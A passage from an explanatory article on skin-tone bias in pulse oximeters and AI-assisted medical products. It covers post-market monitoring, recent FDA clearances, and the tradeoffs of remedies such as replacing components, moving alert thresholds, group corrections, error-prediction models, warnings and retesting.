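The discussion paper also asks whether the agency should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer promises stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit from faster clearance, supports the idea and thinks it may be the most important one in the paper.

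There are good arguments for monitoring after release. Nobody can write a test in advance for everything patients might say to a conversational product. Monitoring also covers people whom early studies tend to leave out, such as patients with both dark skin and poor circulation. It can be fast if hospitals cooperate. Twenty hospitals like the one in the example would together confirm 300 group B cases a month and reach 133 in about two weeks. And if a product helps most patients, a long delay in releasing it harms them too.

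But the evidence manufacturers gather before release is already thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Other kinds of test may be adequate for the many devices that analyze images, but there is still little room to accept less certainty before release.

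The oximeter's history is a strong argument against relying on monitoring when users cannot see the fault. More years on the market add evidence only if someone checks the product against a reference standard, and the manufacturer has less reason to look for a problem once the product is earning money. Even after someone finds a problem, correction can be slow. Of the 182 recalls Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

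The trade is therefore reasonable for faults that users would notice, or where reference checks are cheap enough to make in large numbers. Manufacturers should still test likely weaknesses before release. The symptom app's maker can test its speech recognizer on accented speech in advance, so patients should not have to discover the problem. For faults that no user could see, the FDA would need to require a set number of confirmed cases from each group, selected at random, by a fixed deadline.

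Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. If a clearance lasted one year and required 133 confirmed cases per group, the manufacturer would need about 11 a month from the smallest group. The hospital in the example could supply them by checking one patient in five at random. If the hospital tested only patients who had set off the alert, it could reach 133 sooner, but it would find none of the cases the alert had missed. The FDA would therefore have to check how the manufacturer chose its cases as well as how many it had.

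## Correcting a disparity once its source is known

A hospital that has traced group B's missed cases to the 2-point bias in its oximeters can buy better ones, change the alert, adjust the readings or warn its nurses. The maker of the symptom app has similar choices if the disparity comes from its speech recognizer.

| Remedy | Hospital alert | Symptom app | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair or replace the component | Oximeter with less bias | Recognizer trained on more accents | The supplier repairs it; a builder or user can switch suppliers |
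| Move the threshold for everyone | Alert at 94% instead of 92% | Nurses call patients with lower scores too | The builder, or the user if the setting is adjustable |
| Correct by group | Alert at 94% for group B only | Different recognizers for different accents | The supplier or builder, sometimes the user |
| Correct statistically | Model that predicts the oximeter's errors | Model that flags doubtful transcripts | The builder, or a user with reference data |
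| Warn users | Notice on the monitor | Advice to type instead of speaking | The supplier tells the builder, who tells the user |

### Replacing the component

Two large manufacturers took new oximeter designs through FDA review in spring 2026. The agency cleared Medtronic's on May 1 as part of a portable monitor called the Capnostream 35. The clearance record, reproduced in Innolitics' *Capnostream™35 Portable Respiratory Monitor (PM35MN)* (2026), describes a new processor, Nell-EQ, in an otherwise familiar monitor. The processor calculates SpO2 from the usual ratio of red to infrared light plus "additional patient-specific optical inputs", which the record does not explain. Medtronic tested it on people across the whole Monk skin tone scale and also measured their ITA. The root-mean-square error (Arms) was within 2 points.

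The new monitor's label gives the difference in bias between skin tones, which the old label did not. However, the public record omits that figure, and the accuracy specification is unchanged. Medtronic (2026) says its study met both the FDA's current guidance and the stricter draft. If so, the difference is within the draft's margins, but most of the differences that caused so many missed cases in EXAKT would also have been within them.

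A 510(k) clearance is also weak evidence of improvement. Medtronic concludes in its summary that the monitor performs "in a manner identical to the predicate", meaning the model it replaces.

Philips took a simpler approach with a reusable finger clip that the FDA cleared on May 29. Philips moved the LED and light detector slightly, made the housing more opaque and switched to a calibration curve from its other sensors (FDA, 2026). It tested the clip on healthy volunteers at one center. The FDA record gives an overall Arms of 3 points or less, but no results by skin tone and no number of volunteers.

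The company's own claims go further, with MedTech Dive reporting an Arms of 1.6 and a difference in accuracy of less than 0.5 points between light and dark skin. These figures come from internal testing, according to HospiMedica's *Reusable Pulse Oximetry Sensor Improves Accuracy Across Skin Tones*. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the comparison of skin tones covers only saturations of 85 to 100%. The comparison therefore omits the range where errors on dark skin tend to be largest.

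"Accuracy" may also mean Arms here, as in the company's other figure. Suppose the clip's random error has a standard deviation of 1.5 points on all skin, and its readings have no bias on light skin but average 1.2 points too high on dark skin. Arms is then 1.5 on light skin and 1.9 on dark skin. The claim would be true, but the difference in bias would be more than twice as large as a buyer might assume.

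The FDA (2026) cleared Masimo's Radius VSM wearable monitor on June 4, and the company has since announced two new alerts for it, one for irregular heart rhythms and one for slowed breathing caused by opioids. EconoTimes' *Masimo Says FDA Cleared AFib Detection for Radius VSM Monitor* explains that the opioid alert uses oxygen saturation, so any error in the oximeter can now also affect that alert. Neither announcement describes a correction for skin tone. Masimo maintains that its existing sensors are already accurate, citing an Arms of 1.47 in 49 patients of varied skin tones, but that result rests on only 80 pairs of readings.

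A more radical redesign would replace the LEDs with lasers. After their bench test with nail polish, Pologe and colleagues tried the laser prototype on nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin. The volunteers wore it alongside two commercial oximeters while breathing low-oxygen air.

| Oximeter | Bias, dark skin | Bias, light skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 | +3.07 | +2.27 | 0.80 |
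| Medtronic PM1000N | +3.25 | +1.03 | 2.22 |
| Laser prototype | +0.26 | −0.01 | 0.27 |

This is encouraging, but each group had only nine people. If people's errors vary as much as in the earlier sample-size example, the standard error of each difference is about 0.6 points, so the laser's true difference could be well over 1 point. The researchers also analyzed only readings with a reasonably strong pulse signal, so the results may not apply to patients with poor circulation. The FDA had not approved the prototype for clinical use at the time of the study.

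Replacing a component is slow and expensive even when a good alternative exists. A hospital may own thousands of oximeters, and it cannot buy a new design until regulators clear it.

### Moving the threshold for everyone

The hospital can change its alert threshold immediately. Raising it from 92% to 94%, for example, would reduce the miss rate at a true saturation of 90% from 50% to 16% in group B and from 16% to 2% in group A. It would also cause more false alarms. At a true saturation of 96%, the alert would fire for 16% of group A's patients, up from 2%.

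The total depends on how many patients are healthy. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients a month, 15% of them in group B. In each group, 5% of patients have a true saturation of 90% and the rest have 96%. The table shows monthly patient counts under the oximeter rule alone.

| | Missed, group A | Missed, group B | False alarms, group A | False alarms, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at 92% | 67 | 38 | 184 | 2 |
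| Alert at 94% for everyone | 10 | 12 | 1,281 | 32 |
| Alert at 94% for group B only | 67 | 12 | 184 | 32 |
| Unbiased oximeter, alert at 92% | 67 | 12 | 184 | 32 |

Raising the threshold for everyone catches 83 more patients and causes about 1,130 more false alarms, or roughly 14 for each extra patient caught. That may be acceptable if a false alarm just means a nurse glances at the patient. If nurses start ignoring the alert, some of the benefit will disappear.

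The change also does less for equality than it seems to. Miss rates fall in both groups, but proportionally more in group A. The difference between the two rates shrinks from 34 points to 14, but group B's patients were three times as likely as group A's to be missed before the change and are seven times as likely after it.

The Guardian reported in December 2025 that British police chiefs had raised the match threshold of a system that compares faces with custody photos in a national database. They did so after tests found more false matches for some groups, including women and Black people. The higher threshold reportedly reduced the disparity, but the share of searches that returned any possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later.

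Those figures count possible matches, not correct ones, so they don't show how many useful leads the police lost. Some of the missing matches would have pointed to innocent people. To judge the tradeoff, the police would need to know how often the system found the right person and how often it suggested a wrong one at each threshold, separately for each group. The case does show that a threshold change can be fragile, because the people who use the system see fewer possible matches every day and anyone with access to the setting can undo the change.

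### Correcting by group

If the hospital raises the threshold only for group B, it catches 26 more patients a month and adds 30 false alarms, about one for each extra patient. In theory, this works exactly as well as buying an unbiased oximeter. The strongest argument for it is that the hospital can do it immediately. The hospital is missing patients in group B now, and a better device may be years away.

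The paper version assumes that the hospital knows everyone's group and that the oximeter's error is the same throughout each group. If 20% of each group's patients are recorded in the other group, group B's miss rate is 23% instead of 16%, and group A's false alarm rate doubles to 5%. Variation within a group is a bigger problem. Suppose the oximeter reads 1 point too high for half of group B and 3 points too high for the other half. With the threshold at 94%, the miss rate is 7% in the first half and 31% in the second, even though the correction is right on average. A correction based on race would be especially prone to this.

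Ali Azarbarzin, who led the research on the oximeter's role in sleep apnea scores, has objected that the measurement itself should be fixed. A practical reason to agree is that a corrected reading would reach the alert, the early warning score, the sleep laboratory and the insurer's rule on home oxygen, which all use the same SpO2 value. Adjusting thresholds instead would require a different one for each group in each of these uses, and if somebody forgot one, the disparity would persist there unnoticed.

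But this is a reason to prefer repair where possible, not to leave the alert unchanged in the meantime. A hospital could measure skin tone near the sensor and adjust the threshold gradually as skin tone varies, which avoids both using race and drawing sharp boundaries between groups. Medtronic's processor seems to do something similar inside the oximeter, if its "patient-specific" inputs respond to pigment. At that point, there is little difference between correcting by group and fixing the measurement.

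In the symptom app, a group correction might send each recording to the recognizer that works best for the speaker's accent. Patients could choose their accent from a list, though some would find that intrusive or pick the wrong one. If software guesses the accent instead, the app gains another hidden component, which may make most of its mistakes on people whose accents are already hard to recognize.

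### Predicting the errors with a model

A hospital that can't change the oximeter might train a model to recognize when a reading is likely to be wrong. Sato, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a bedside-available machine learning model to predict discrepancies*, did this with 19,804 pairs of oximeter (SpO2) and arterial blood (SaO2) readings from US intensive care units. In 26% of the pairs, the oximeter read at least 3 points too high. The model estimates the chance of such an error from the patient's age, sex, race, body mass index, vital signs and treatment, to help doctors decide whether to draw blood.

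The best of three methods had an AUC of 0.73 on held-out data from the same source, but only 0.56 on records from a different hospital, which is little better than guessing. When refitted on that hospital's records from 2008 to 2013, the model had an AUC of 0.70 on those from 2014 to 2019.

Suppose a hospital can draw blood for only the fifth of readings that look most suspicious. If the model's scores follow a bell curve among both accurate and inaccurate readings, an AUC of 0.73 would let the hospital find about 40% of the large errors. An AUC of 0.56 would let it find 25%, and choosing at random would find 20%. A hospital that installed the model because of its published score would do little better than choosing at random, unless it had enough blood samples to refit the model first.

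Part of the drop may come from the original test. The data contained about four pairs per admission, and Sato and colleagues acknowledge that repeated readings from the same patients could bias the results. If some of a patient's readings were in the training data and others in the test data, the model could have learned patterns specific to that patient.

The target is also only loosely related to harm. Among the readings that were at least 3 points too high, half were 99% or 100%, and many of those patients probably had plenty of oxygen. A model for this purpose should instead predict whether a patient with a reassuring reading has dangerously low oxygen.

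The model also might not reduce a disparity. The counts in the study imply that large errors affected 25% of readings from White patients, 31% from Black patients and 42% from Asian patients, but 86% of the readings came from White patients. A model can detect errors well in the largest group but poorly in others, so it needs to be tested on each group before anyone uses it as a remedy.

### Warning users

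A warning is the cheapest remedy, and the FDA issued one about oximeters in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. A nurse who knows that readings can be too high on dark skin may order a blood test for a patient who shows 94% but looks unwell. In effect, the nurse applies a group-specific threshold from memory. If nurses applied that threshold to half of group B's patients, the miss rate at a true saturation of 90% would be 33%, about halfway between the rate with no remedy and the rate with a changed alert.

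The statement "Skin pigmentation may affect accuracy" omits the direction and size of the error. A nurse could act on a more specific statement, such as "Reads about 2 points too high on dark skin at saturations near 90%", and the hospital's engineers could use it to adjust the alert.

Warnings work worst for the components that most need them. A warning label has no effect on an automated alert, and someone who looks only at the Capnostream's summary index of breathing has little reason to look up a note about its oximeter. The builder therefore has to turn a warning about the component into one about the product, for instance that the index may be too reassuring for some patients. In the symptom app, the notice should appear before the patient speaks and offer a real alternative, such as typing or calling the practice.

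### Retesting after a fix

Any product that has adapted to a component's errors can get worse when those errors disappear, as in the earlier example of a model that had learned to compensate for the oximeter. Thresholds set by hand carry the same risk. Suppose the hospital raises group B's threshold to 94% and buys unbiased oximeters a year later, but nobody remembers to change the threshold back. Group B's false alarms would rise from 32 a month to 226, and staff might conclude that the new oximeters were faulty.

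The changeover is even harder if it happens gradually. While old and new oximeters are both in use, no single threshold for group B is right for both, so the alert software has to identify which device produced each reading. The model number may not be enough. In the FDA record, Philips's new clip has the same two model numbers (M1196A and M1196T) as the older clip it was compared with, although its calibration curve is different. The housing and cable colors have also changed, but software can't detect that.

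A retest should cover everything that receives the component's output. In Medtronic's monitor, SpO2 also goes to a second module, which uses it to calculate the breathing index and the number of oxygen drops per hour. The clearance record lists that module's outputs as unchanged and gives no results for them by skin tone. But if the old processor understated the size of drops by a tenth on dark skin, as the rough estimate for sleep studies suggested, correcting the error would raise the count of 4-point drops by about 11% in those patients. The new count would be more accurate, yet a doctor comparing it with last year's might think the patient was getting worse.

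The symptom app needs the same kind of retest before its maker switches recognizers. The maker fine-tuned the summarizer on the old recognizer's transcripts, so the summarizer was not trained on the new one's mistakes. If the results get worse for any group, the maker can retrain the summarizer on the new recognizer's transcripts and test again.
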